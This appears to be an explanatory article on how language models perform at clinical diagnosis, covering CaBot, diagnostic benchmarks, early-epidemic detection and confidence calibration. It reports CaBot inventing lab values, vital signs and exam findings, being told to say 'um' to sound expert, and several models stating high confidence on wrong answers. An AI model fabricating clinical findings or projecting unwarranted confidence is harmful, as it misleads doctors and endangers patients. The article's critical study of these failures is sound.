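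At first, the difference between these answers would hardly have affected treatment, because the hospital started antibiotics before it knew the species. Later it could have mattered a great deal, because antibiotics don't remove a toothpick, and bacteria from the gut can keep reaching the kidney and the blood while it stays in place. Advisory Board's *An 18-year-old was on the verge of death. The culprit?* (2019) describes an earlier case of an athlete who nearly died over three weeks from a toothpick he didn't know he had swallowed. His first blood tests and CT scan were normal. Almost 10% of 136 reported toothpick injuries were fatal, but the true share is probably lower because doctors are more likely to write up severe cases.

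A doctor acting on the second answer might still have found the toothpick by putting a camera into the duodenum to look for the hole. The patient's outcome would then have depended on what CaBot recommended next, which neither verdict covers.

Two discussions can also agree on the diagnosis but differ on what to do, a difference that a score based on the diagnosis alone would miss. The New Yorker's *Prompt Diagnosis* (2025), which Harvard Medical School reposted, describes a public contest in July 2025 between CaBot and Daniel Restrepo, an internist and co-author of the CaBot paper. The patient had a fever, a rash on his shins and swollen ankles. Both diagnosed Löfgren syndrome, a form of sarcoidosis, which is an inflammatory disease and not an infection. But CaBot also advised a lymph-node biopsy, which most experts consider unnecessary for this condition.

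Dhaliwal has a similar objection to the whole exercise. Later in the New Yorker article, he says that asking an AI to solve a case is "starting with the end". He would prefer help with "wayfinding", which means choosing each step towards a diagnosis.

### How CaBot writes a discussion

CaBot runs on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025 and has since replaced. *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes the system built around it. Software first converts the case presentation into an embedding, a long list of numbers designed so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. It compares this embedding with those of more than 6,000 other Case Records and picks the two closest, by default from within two years of the case. CaBot receives only the part of each record in which the expert argues for a diagnosis,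 with instructions to reproduce the style.

The model then searches the medical literature up to 25 times. The collection holds about 1.6 million abstracts from 204 leading journals. Each query also becomes an embedding, and the software looks for the abstracts at the smallest distance from it:

distance = √[(*q*₁ − *a*₁)² + (*q*₂ − *a*₂)² + …]

Here *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the numbers for the query, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are those for the abstract. A small distance means that the two texts are about similar things, but the abstract may not support what CaBot goes on to claim. After the searches, CaBot writes its argument, and it can also produce slides with spoken commentary.

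Buckley and colleagues describe a design in which CaBot looks up two old cases each time, mainly as models of style. NEJM Clinician describes CaBot as "trained on" all the published Case Records, which is misleading if it suggests that the developers retrained o3 on them.

The developers revised CaBot repeatedly after physicians commented on it, to make it sound more like an expert. They discouraged bullet points and told it to leave out introductions and conclusions, as the journal's discussants do. For the spoken version, they told it to say "uh" and "um".

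### Doctors who took the AI for the human

Buckley and colleagues gave five internal medicine doctors pairs of written discussions of the same case, one by CaBot and one by the journal's expert, and asked them which was which. The doctors got it wrong in 46 of 62 trials (74%), counting one "unsure" as wrong.

The doctors guessed right only 26% of the time. They would have been right about half the time if they couldn't tell the texts apart, so they apparently noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. One doctor found an expert's text "crazy verbose and really hard to follow" and would have been shocked to learn that a physician wrote it. The doctors seem to have expected the clearer text to be the human one.

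The sample is effectively smaller than 62 trials because the texts came in 31 pairs, and a reader who attributes one text in a pair to the expert will normally attribute the other to CaBot. If the result is counted as 23 wrong answers out of 31, guessing would still produce it only about 1% of the time. But there were only five readers, and one or two with a firm but mistaken idea of how AI writes could have shifted the total. The researchers also left out cases in which the expert had made figures or tables, which may have removed some of the best human discussions.

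For 22 cases, doctors also rated both discussions on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave CaBot higher scores for overall quality, for its citations (which may themselves affect trust), and for how well it justified the diagnosis and engaged learners.

The published ratings don't separate CaBot's correct discussions from its incorrect ones, so they don't show directly whether the incorrect ones read as well. But some of the 22 discussions were very probably wrong, because o3 put the wrong diagnosis first in 40% of the wider set of cases. At that rate, about nine of the 22 would have argued for a wrong answer, and the doctors still preferred CaBot's writing overall.

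A doctor therefore can't rely on how well an argument is written to detect a mistake. When a junior colleague presents a case, hesitating or presenting the details in a muddled order may show that they're unsure. CaBot says "um" because its developers told it to, so its hesitation doesn't indicate doubt about the diagnosis.

### Findings that nobody had reported

The physician who wrote the New Yorker article later tested CaBot on a non-infectious case whose diagnosis was already known. A software engineer had gone for a long bike ride, felt painfully full at dinner and woke that night with sharp abdominal pain. An emergency clinic told him he was constipated, but part of his large intestine had twisted, and surgeons at a second hospital removed about six feet of his intestines.

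The writer first gave CaBot only a loose account: the ride, the dinner, the pain, the vomiting and the two emergency visits. CaBot answered with a polished presentation full of made-up laboratory values, vital signs and examination findings. The presentation included the line "When you rock him gently, you hear that classic succussion splash" (the sound of liquid in a swollen stomach). It even described a CT scan of the stomach. CaBot wrongly diagnosed a twisted stomach.

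The writer then entered a formal summary of the second emergency visit, and this time CaBot didn't seem to invent anything. It diagnosed a blockage in the small intestine and advised calling surgeons early. The diagnosis was also slightly wrong, because the twist was in the large intestine. But according to the New Yorker article, a surgeon would have found the twist anyway, so the treatment would have been nearly the same as with the correct diagnosis.

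The writer suspects that the summary worked better because it contained more data, sorted by importance. Another possible reason is that CaBot is given two example discussions of patients who had extensive tests. Writing in the same style requires test results, and a model that has none may make up plausible ones. Each version was tried only once, which isn't enough to confirm either explanation.

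Searching the literature doesn't solve this problem. Caruso writes that the searches help CaBot avoid factual hallucinations, and they may do so for claims about medicine. But CaBot can't use them to check the patient's blood pressure, because no journal abstract contains it.

Anyone who has the chart can easily catch invented findings, unlike the doubtful reasoning in Grok's reply about the patient with influenza. The danger is greater when a colleague reads only the AI's presentation. If an infection is suspected, an invented normal temperature or white cell count could persuade that colleague that blood cultures aren't needed.

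CaBot did much better on cases from the JAMA medical journals. It made only a few errors, although in one it diagnosed a viral mouth ulcer as cancer. ChatGPT misdiagnosed about half of the cases the writer gave it.

### How often CaBot is right

Buckley and colleagues also turned the Case Records into a set of tests for AI called CPC-Bench. CPC stands for clinicopathological conference, the traditional name for this kind of case discussion. The set draws on 7,102 cases and has ten tasks, including listing diagnoses, choosing medical tests and interpreting images. The model behind CaBot, o3, correctly answered 88% of the multiple-choice questions about the written cases and 72% of those about the cases' images.

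The diagnosis task is the closest match to Case 28. On 377 cases from 2015 to early 2025, o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% and in its top ten in 84%. The New Yorker article gives a figure of about 60% for CaBot itself. If CaBot's leading diagnosis in Case 28 was wrong, that was not unusual, since its first choice is wrong in about two cases out of five.

Most doctors do worse than o3. In an earlier study, 20 internal medicine doctors who could search online put the right diagnosis first in 24% of 302 such cases and listed it in 45%. Dhaliwal is harder to beat. When the researchers compared o3 with the journal's own experts on cases from the 2000s and 2010s, o3 scored 87% and the experts 86%. The scoring was probably more lenient than for the 60% figure.

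UCSF CODEX introduced the case by saying that AI "is not yet capable of independent medical diagnosis". One case can't establish that, or that CaBot is as good as Dhaliwal. In *Generative AI and Medical Diagnosis*, a talk to hospital doctors in December 2025, Manrai followed the two videos with a slide that read "so this is one (or two) cases". Manrai also listed hallucinations and automation bias among the unsolved problems.

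The benchmark figures also have weaknesses. Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each answer matched the reference diagnosis, and it agreed with doctors 86% of the time on a check sample. The 60% therefore also depends on how close an answer has to be, the question on which Harvard and UCSF disagree. On the same benchmark, o3's choice of next test was rated appropriate in 98% of cases, but a plan gets full marks if it includes everything the doctors did, no matter how many other tests it adds.

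The 60% figure covers all of medicine, so it isn't an estimate for infections. It also doesn't seem to come from memorized answers, because the models did about as well on cases published after their training data ended. Case 28 appeared more than a year after o3's training cutoff.

A larger problem is that the case presentations already include the results of much of the diagnostic work. When the researchers revealed each case in stages, o3 listed the right diagnosis in only 27% of cases after the first event, and this rose by 29 percentage points by the fifth. Given only the images and tables, it listed the right diagnosis in 40% of cases. Removing the normal findings, many of which a doctor had to think of checking, lowered the share of correct first choices by about 4 or 5 percentage points.

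Real emergency patients don't come with a finished file. In Case 28, somebody had to notice a strip of tissue between the duodenum and the kidney on the scans. Without that observation, Dhaliwal would have had much less reason to suspect a hole in the duodenum. However, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) describes a later study in which an OpenAI model also did well on hospital records from triage onwards.

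## First reports of COVID-19, Zika and mpox, and other cases with little to go on

Doctors who see the first patients in an epidemic have no name for the disease. To test how language models handle such patients, Nguyen and colleagues took early case reports of COVID-19, Zika and mpox, removed the explicit diagnostic terms and gave the rest to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to judge whether the illness had pandemic potential, so they could detect a case without naming the disease.

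Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest sensitivity across the three diseases. GPT-5 was inconsistent and did poorly on mpox, perhaps partly because of the question it was asked. Mpox spreads mainly through close contact, so a model could recognize it and still answer that it was unlikely to cause a pandemic.

A warning system also has to avoid false alarms, which sensitivity doesn't measure. A model that answered "yes" for every patient with a fever would detect every case. If one feverish patient in 10,000 has the new disease, and a model flags 90% of those patients and 5% of the other feverish patients, then by Bayes' rule a flagged patient has about a 0.2% chance of having the disease. The model would raise more than 500 alarms for each real case.

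Case reports are also easier to diagnose than ordinary patients in one respect. Doctors write them because something about the patient stood out, and they usually describe that feature in detail. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they had few reports, all in English and without images, and that the diseases were already known when they ran the test.

### Why a new disease is harder

That last limitation is the most serious. All three models learned from text written long after these epidemics began, probably including some of the same case reports. Deleting the word "Zika" leaves the rash, the red eyes and the recent trip to Brazil, and a model trained on thousands of descriptions of Zika may recognize the combination. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of how the model would have done in 2015. Failures are more informative, because a model that misses a disease covered in its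 training would probably do no better with one that nobody has described.

Buckley and colleagues used cases published after a model's training ended, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the diseases in new cases are usually already described in the training text. A fairer test would need either a capable model whose training text stopped before the epidemic or an outbreak that is new to everyone.

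Bayes' rule shows what goes wrong when the true disease isn't on the list. Imagine a patient with pneumonia early in an outbreak. The doctor thinks influenza or bacteria are almost certainly the cause but keeps 2% for "something else". An influenza test that detects 90% of infections comes back negative, and antibiotics that work in 90% of bacterial pneumonias don't help. If the test has no false positives and the unknown disease doesn't respond to antibiotics, the probabilities change as follows:

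| Explanation | At the start | After the negative test and failed antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 50% | 42% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 48% | 41% |
| Something else | 2% | 17% |

At 17%, the doctor has good reason to isolate the patient and send samples to a specialist laboratory. A doctor who started with 0% for "something else" would still be at 0%, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. Given the same findings, that doctor would consider influenza and bacteria about equally likely.

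A language model can answer "an unknown virus", but it is more likely to name a familiar disease because nearly all the patients in its training text had an illness with a name. The nearest familiar disease is influenza for COVID-19, dengue for Zika and chickenpox for mpox. Each diagnosis would look reasonable, and a doctor who accepted it might not isolate the patient or warn anyone.

A single patient is seldom enough to reveal a new disease. *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing* describes other techniques that researchers use to look for emerging infections, such as grouping cases to find those that deviate from known patterns. A chatbot that answers one doctor about one patient has no access to similar cases elsewhere.

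### First visits to clinics in Nigeria

Even before doctors can name an illness, judging whether it is likely to be viral helps them decide whether to isolate the patient, prescribe antibiotics or use a scarce laboratory test. *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs* (Luebbert, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four open models could make this judgement from records of first visits to four Nigerian hospitals. The records contained what staff knew at the time, such as vital signs, symptoms, travel and contact with animals. Later laboratory tests for viruses including Lassa, Ebola and dengue showed which illnesses were viral. The non-viral group included malaria patients, whom doctors often struggle to distinguish from people with viral fevers.

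Given only the patient's record, none of the four language models did better than random guessing. Two conventional statistical programs were right 79% and 81% of the time, but they had the advantage of being trained on other patients from the same hospitals, while the language models had no data from those hospitals. The researchers then gave the language models either a summary of 40 local cases or the diagnoses of the 20 most similar patients. Both helped, but the language models still did worse than the statistical programs. They did worse even when given one program's prediction for the same patient, so they must sometimes have given a wrong diagnosis when the program's was right.

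Clinicians' own first guesses were right in 54.8% of cases. This figure probably underestimates their accuracy, because it comes from an optional form box where they could write only one suspected diagnosis.

The models were also instructed to answer "unknown" when they had too little information, but they rarely did. This is what one would expect if, as Kalai and colleagues argue, training rewards guessing. These were open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, and today's strongest models might do better.

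Luebbert and colleagues trained a small Google model, Gemma, to do better at the task, and its accuracy improved. But their method may have made it overconfident. Apart from a tiny constant, their reward formula simplifies to the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer:

reward = *p* if the illness was viral, and 1 − *p* if it was not

Suppose the findings justify a probability of 60%. If the model reports 60%, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. If it reports 100%, its average reward is 0.60. Training would therefore move its reported probability towards 100%. A reward of one minus the squared error would avoid this, because the average reward would be 0.76 for reporting 60% and 0.60 for reporting 100%.

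### Teaching cases revealed in stages

New diseases are rare, but doctors see patients with incomplete findings every day. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) describes the test of 21 models at Mass General Brigham, which followed cases from incomplete findings through to treatment. The researchers used 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They revealed the history, examination and laboratory results in steps, and asked along the way which diseases to consider, which tests to order, what the final diagnosis was and how to treat it. They ran every vignette three times on each model and collected 16,254 answers.

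The models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but their failure rate on early differentials was often above 80%. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports a failure rate above 80% for all 21 models.

The scoring rule explains much of this contrast. Several diseases can be correct at the first stage, and a model failed if it missed any of them or included an incorrect one. A final diagnosis is much easier to get completely right when there is only one disease to name.

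Rao and colleagues also calculated accuracy as the proportion correct, which gives partial credit, and the models scored between 81% and 90% over all the questions. In their statistical analysis, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final diagnosis questions. If the final diagnoses were 90% to 100% correct, the early differentials were roughly 70% to 80% correct. The differential is still the weakest stage, but these scores are much better than a failure rate above 80% suggests.

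Both figures can describe the same answers. Suppose a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all six right is 0.75⁶, or about 18%, so it would fail about 82% of such questions.

The rule also treats two very different mistakes as equal, so the failure rate doesn't show which one happened. Including an unnecessary disease on the list may lead only to an extra blood test, but the patient may die if a necessary one is left out, as could have happened in the case of fungal pneumonia after influenza.

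The models' combined scores, from 0.64 to 0.78, are also easy to misread. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy in five areas on a five-pointed chart and measured the area of the resulting shape as a share of the largest possible one. With accuracies *a* to *e* in order around the chart, this comes to:

score = (*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*)/5

A model with 90% accuracy in every area therefore scores 0.81, so Grok 4's score of 0.78 doesn't mean it got 22% of the questions wrong.

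### Settling on an answer too soon

Rao and colleagues argue that the differentials are weak because models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", while clinicians keep several possibilities open and refine them. Doctors are known to narrow too early as well, and with infections this can mean that nobody tests for the right microbe.

But the failure rates alone don't establish narrowing, because a model that listed too many diseases would fail under the same rule. The study also had no human comparison, so it can't show that doctors would have kept more possibilities open.

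Any narrowing in the experiment often seems to have been reversible. The software sent each model its own earlier answers along with the new findings, so a poor first list was still part of the input when the model chose the final diagnosis. Even so, the final diagnosis was usually right. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when DeepSeek-V3 identified cases of a rare disease it had first left out.

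The researchers gave the new findings even to models that had failed the previous step, as Wu and colleagues did with the fungal pneumonia. On a ward, those findings might never have come after such a failure.

More recent systems are meant to address this by collecting information in steps. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes one that simulates a panel of clinical experts and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Rao and colleagues tested models without web search or other tools and didn't switch on optional reasoning settings, so their results show what the models could do unaided. Models built for reasoning still averaged 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the others. The vignettes are public, so some models may have been trained on them.

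### Emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about early diagnosis. They randomly selected 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and divided each patient's record into three stages, starting with triage, when staff decide how urgently a new arrival needs care. At each stage, OpenAI's o1, the older GPT-4o and two experienced internal medicine physicians each listed up to five diagnoses.

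Two other physicians scored the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. A score of 5 meant the list contained the exact diagnosis, and a 4 meant it contained something very close. The table shows how often each participant's lists scored 4 or 5.

| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
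| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model diagnosed 51 patients correctly and the better of the two physicians diagnosed 42. Everyone did worst at this stage, but it was also where the model had its largest lead, which shrank to two patients by admission. This complicates the claim that models are especially weak when information is scarce, because in this experiment the lack of information hurt the physicians more.

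Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* attributes the emergency results to o1-preview, but the researchers used that version for the written cases and the full o1 for the emergency patients. An earlier preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reported similar results for 79 patients, with triage figures of 65.8% for o1 and 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians. The published version includes three fewer patients and no longer uses the word "superhuman".

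In one of the real cases, the patient's heart was inflamed, and the model flagged a recorded history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, as the possible explanation. That was correct, according to Michigan Public. Lupus isn't an infection, but a history of it also matters when diagnosing one, since many lupus drugs weaken the immune system and make unusual microbes more likely. A model can process years of notes in seconds, while a doctor at triage has no time to read them. The model would have had much less information if the patient had never been to that hospital.

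The experiment has several weaknesses. With 76 patients, the model's true success rate at triage could plausibly be from about 56% to 77%. Two physicians are too few to represent the profession, and these two specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. They also worked from text alone, whereas doctors normally learn a good deal from seeing and hearing a patient. The reviewers gave a list the same score only 54% of the time. They did at least judge without knowing the source, since when asked to guess it, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

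In a critical letter, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd calls the emergency experiment "well-engineered" but distinguishes listing diagnoses from reasoning about them. The scoring does reward longer lists. A model will readily fill all five places, while a physician who stopped at two or three would have had fewer chances to include the right disease.

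### How both results can be right

Rao and colleagues found early differentials very poor, but Brodeur and colleagues found them better than doctors'. A difference between models can't explain this, because both studies tested o1. Brodeur and colleagues checked whether the list included the disease the patient turned out to have, while Rao and colleagues checked whether it included everything a doctor should have considered.

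A model might suggest malaria, typhoid and dengue for a traveller with a fever who has just returned from a region with an Ebola outbreak. If the patient has malaria, the list would get full marks in the Boston experiment. It would fail in the other experiment if the answer key included Ebola, and it should, because staff would need to isolate the patient until they had ruled Ebola out.

The same answers can get different results depending on how they are scored. Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview 143 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s difficult cases, the series that includes the toothpick case. The right diagnosis came first in 52% of its lists and appeared somewhere in 78.3%. Counting close or helpful suggestions as well raises the figure to 97.9%. The model scored 79.8% on cases published before its training ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that was not statistically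 significant.

The model's success rate at triage was 67.1%, higher than either physician's, but for about one patient in three its list contained nothing close to the right diagnosis. Using the model would help if its list replaced a doctor's, which was worse on average, but not if it falsely reassured someone who would otherwise have kept looking.

A smaller experiment by Brodeur and colleagues came closest to addressing the question in the Ebola example. On 18 teaching cases, they counted how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared in o1-preview's list at triage. The median was 92%, but in the worst quarter of cases the list included no more than about 62% of them. The model did not do significantly better than GPT-4, residents or senior physicians. o1's advantage in naming the eventual diagnosis may not extend to the dangerous alternatives, though 18 cases are too few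 to be sure.

Emergency doctors also have to make other decisions before they have a diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues concede that these doctors are often more concerned with how urgently a patient needs care, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models' urgency ratings with those of emergency physicians for 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best two, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same level as the physician for 61.7% of patients. Their agreement was 0.467 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 Instant did poorly on every measure. The study used the physicians' ratings as the standard, so a model that disagreed was not necessarily wrong.

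## A test of stated confidence when clinical information is missing

A model that lacks important facts about a patient can still be useful if it lowers its confidence, because the doctor then knows to look further. In an August 2026 study, Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested whether models do this. They drew 500 four-option questions at random from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance examinations, and gave them to three OpenAI models and two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

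In the first experiment, the researchers added a warning but did not change the question or its options. In the mildest version, they noted that some clinical details might be incomplete. In the strongest, they told the model that the information might not be enough for a certain diagnosis and that it should answer cautiously if unsure. In the second experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

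Each model had to state its confidence as a number along with its answer. The researchers also recorded the probability each model computed for the letter it chose (A, B, C or D), except for GPT-5, because OpenAI doesn't provide that figure.

### Three ways to score confidence

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group and weight it by the group's size:

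expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n* is the total number of answers and *n*ₘ is the number in group *m*. Suppose a model makes 100 diagnoses. It gives 60 of them at 95% confidence, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 at 70% confidence, and 28 of those (70%) are right. Then:

expected calibration error = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09

The unsafe confident error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong and have a stated confidence at or above a threshold, which Tahermazandarani and colleagues set at 80%. In the example, 12 of the diagnoses with a stated confidence of 95% are wrong, so the rate is 12%. The 12 wrong diagnoses at 70% don't count because they are below the threshold.

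This rate can matter more to a patient than the average gap. A second model could make the same 100 diagnoses but state 65% wherever the first stated 95%. Its gap on those 60 diagnoses would also be 15 points, so its calibration error would also be 0.09, but its unsafe confident error rate would be zero. A doctor who reads "95%" may start treatment and stop testing, but would probably order another test after reading "65%". The average gap is the same for both models because it counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally.

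A model could get an unsafe rate of zero by never stating more than 79% confidence. The rate is also a share of all answers, but a doctor looking at a diagnosis given at 95% would want to know how many diagnoses at that level are wrong. In the example, that is 12 out of 60, or 20%.

Researchers use the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which neither of the previous measures shows. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The first model in the example scores only 0.57, because it gave half of its wrong diagnoses with 95% confidence.

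### A warning added to the question

The table shows each model's results with no warning and with the strongest one.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Unsafe confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 3.4% → 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 18.0% → 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 24.8% → 16.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 22.2% → 21.2% |
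| Mistral-7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 49.8% → 49.2% |

Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models failed to account for the uncertainty. Their abstract also says that accuracy fell as uncertainty increased, but their results show almost no change in accuracy, which weakens the conclusion. The warning removed no information from the question, and the models answered about as accurately as before, so good calibration did not require lower confidence. The more serious problem is that, even before any warning, Mistral was right half the time and stated 99% confidence on average.

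The warnings also had a larger effect than the averages suggest. The share of wrong answers that GPT-4o-mini gave at high confidence fell from 84% without a warning to 51% with the strongest one. For GPT-4o, it fell from 83% to 66%. A sentence in the prompt therefore moved a fair number of errors below the high-confidence threshold, although it may have done the same to some right answers.

### The right answer removed

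The second experiment gave much worse results. With the correct option gone, the only acceptable choice was the one about insufficient information.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean stated confidence | Unsafe confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
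| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |

The LLaMA figures are only a rough guide. The researchers also report that LLaMA answered 79.8% of the questions incorrectly overall, and this share can't be smaller than its share of confident wrong answers.

GPT-5 chose the acceptable option half as often as GPT-4o, yet it made fewer than half as many confident errors. It usually picked a wrong answer but stated lower confidence in it. Only 23% of its wrong answers came with high confidence, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. GPT-5's stated confidence would therefore have given a doctor more warning, although GPT-4o would have been more useful to a doctor who relied on the model to say that it couldn't answer. Even GPT-5's confidence fell far too little, dropping by 12 percentage points while its accuracy dropped by 64.

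The models' internal probabilities would not always have helped. GPT-4o's averaged 88%, slightly higher than its stated confidence. LLaMA's averaged 28%, far below its stated confidence of 97% and barely above the 25% that each of four equally likely options would get.

This experiment removes an answer, though, and leaves all the facts of the case in place. The question usually still contained enough information to work out the right answer, so "insufficient information" was not strictly true, and a capable model might have rejected it for that reason. "None of these" would have been a fairer option. The test is more like working from a differential diagnosis that omits the true disease, as in the case of fungal pneumonia, than like diagnosing a patient whose test results haven't come back.

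### Findings withheld

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, withheld findings from the models. They divided each case into the history, the physical examination, imaging and other tests, then gave the models the history with different combinations of the rest. They had each model answer ten times from each combination to estimate its actual chance of being right. They took its confidence to be the probability it assigned to answering now instead of asking for more information.

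One case was a two-day-old boy with a swollen abdomen who was vomiting bile. He had Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Given only the history, the model Qwen3.5-9B was right in two out of ten attempts, but its confidence was 96%. After it was also given an X-ray, which showed a blockage but not the cause, it was right in four out of ten, with 99% confidence. Once it also had the biopsy, which settles the diagnosis, it was right every time.

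Calibration alone doesn't rule this out. A model that stated 60% both from the boy's history and after his biopsy would match its average accuracy (20% and then 100%), but the number would be no help in deciding whether to do the biopsy. Li and colleagues therefore add a second requirement for any two sets of findings from the same patient:

change in confidence ≈ change in the chance of being right

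A model failed this requirement in an experiment that included infections. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) had a model act as the doctor for 551 simulated patients based on real hospital records. It interviewed them, ordered tests and chose a diagnosis. Each patient had one of seven conditions, including pneumonia and urinary tract infection. Another model played the patient. In one version, the researchers withheld the medical history from this second model, so its replies could be unreliable.

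Overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. For pneumonia, accuracy fell even as the model computed a higher probability for its diagnosis and its written reasoning sounded more assured. Both measures of confidence stayed above 0.90 out of 1. The simulated patients could also say false things, so missing information may not be the only cause.

### The number a model states

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) found almost no connection between stated confidence and accuracy in a task other than diagnosis. The researchers generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 radiology reports, then had GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer them and rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. The correlation between confidence and answer quality was at most 0.124, so confidence accounted for at most about 1.5% of the variation in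 quality.

Part of the explanation is that the ratings hardly varied. GPT-4o mini rated 84% of its answers 9 out of 10, and Grok rated 69% of its answers 10 out of 10. A high rating was therefore almost useless for judging whether an answer was adequate. Among answers that GPT-4o mini rated 8 or more, 16.1% were inadequate, the same share as among all its answers. Of 146 errors serious enough to misinform a patient, the models rated 129 (88.4%) at 8 or more. Claude did better than the others, rating 16 of its 26 such errors that high. Another language model graded most of the answers, but it agreed with a panel of radiologists on 90.5% of a check sample.

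Stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in the diagnostic cases Li and colleagues used. For Kimi K2.6 and two Qwen models, its AUC was 0.69 to 0.77 on emergency patients with one of four abdominal diseases. That is well above the 0.5 expected by chance, but a wrong answer would still get a higher confidence than a right one at least one time in five.

The probability a model computes for its answer can be a little more accurate than the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 2,487 questions from the US medical licensing examination. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. The computed probability scored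 better for every model, but for GPT-4o the scores were close, at 0.09 for the computed probability and 0.10 for the stated confidence.

### Asking the same question several times

If a model gives a different diagnosis each time it is run on the same patient, its diagnoses are probably not well supported. Zhang and colleagues ran each simulated patient five times and used software to measure how similar the five diagnoses were in meaning. This agreement had an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for the model's computed probability. Agreement also fell sharply when the researchers withheld the history, as a warning sign should. For one patient with a urinary tract infection whose record lacked the urine test result, the diagnosis changed from run to run.

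Zhang and colleagues then worked out what would happen if a hospital let the model handle only the patients for whom agreement was at least 0.90. The model would handle 272 of the 551 patients and misdiagnose three. Doctors would review the other 279, including 49 the model had misdiagnosed. Using ten runs instead of five would reduce the three errors to one, but five runs already take about five times as much computing as a single run.

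Agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. In a harder set of published cases, one model kept diagnosing acute pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, in a patient who later turned out to have tuberculosis. Physicians who reviewed the case thought the answer was reasonable for a first visit, but a doctor who took the agreement as proof might not have looked for tuberculosis. The AUC on this harder set was 0.719. That is within the range of 0.68 to 0.79 from an earlier study of open-ended clinical scenarios, which *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* cites.

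How often a model repeats the same answer is also a poor estimate of its chance of being right. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that agreement overestimated that chance for o1 and for several Gemini and DeepSeek models, so getting the same diagnosis nine times out of ten doesn't mean it is 90% certain.

### How predictable a diagnosis is

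Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tried a method that doesn't ask the diagnosing model anything. A small separate model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, processed the text of a case report up to the diagnosis. The researchers then calculated how predictable each candidate diagnosis was as the next words:

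perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of tokens in the diagnosis, and *p*ᵢ is the probability of each token given the case and the tokens before it. A diagnosis of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 has a perplexity of 1/√(0.5 × 0.02), or 10. A lower perplexity means the diagnosis is more predictable.

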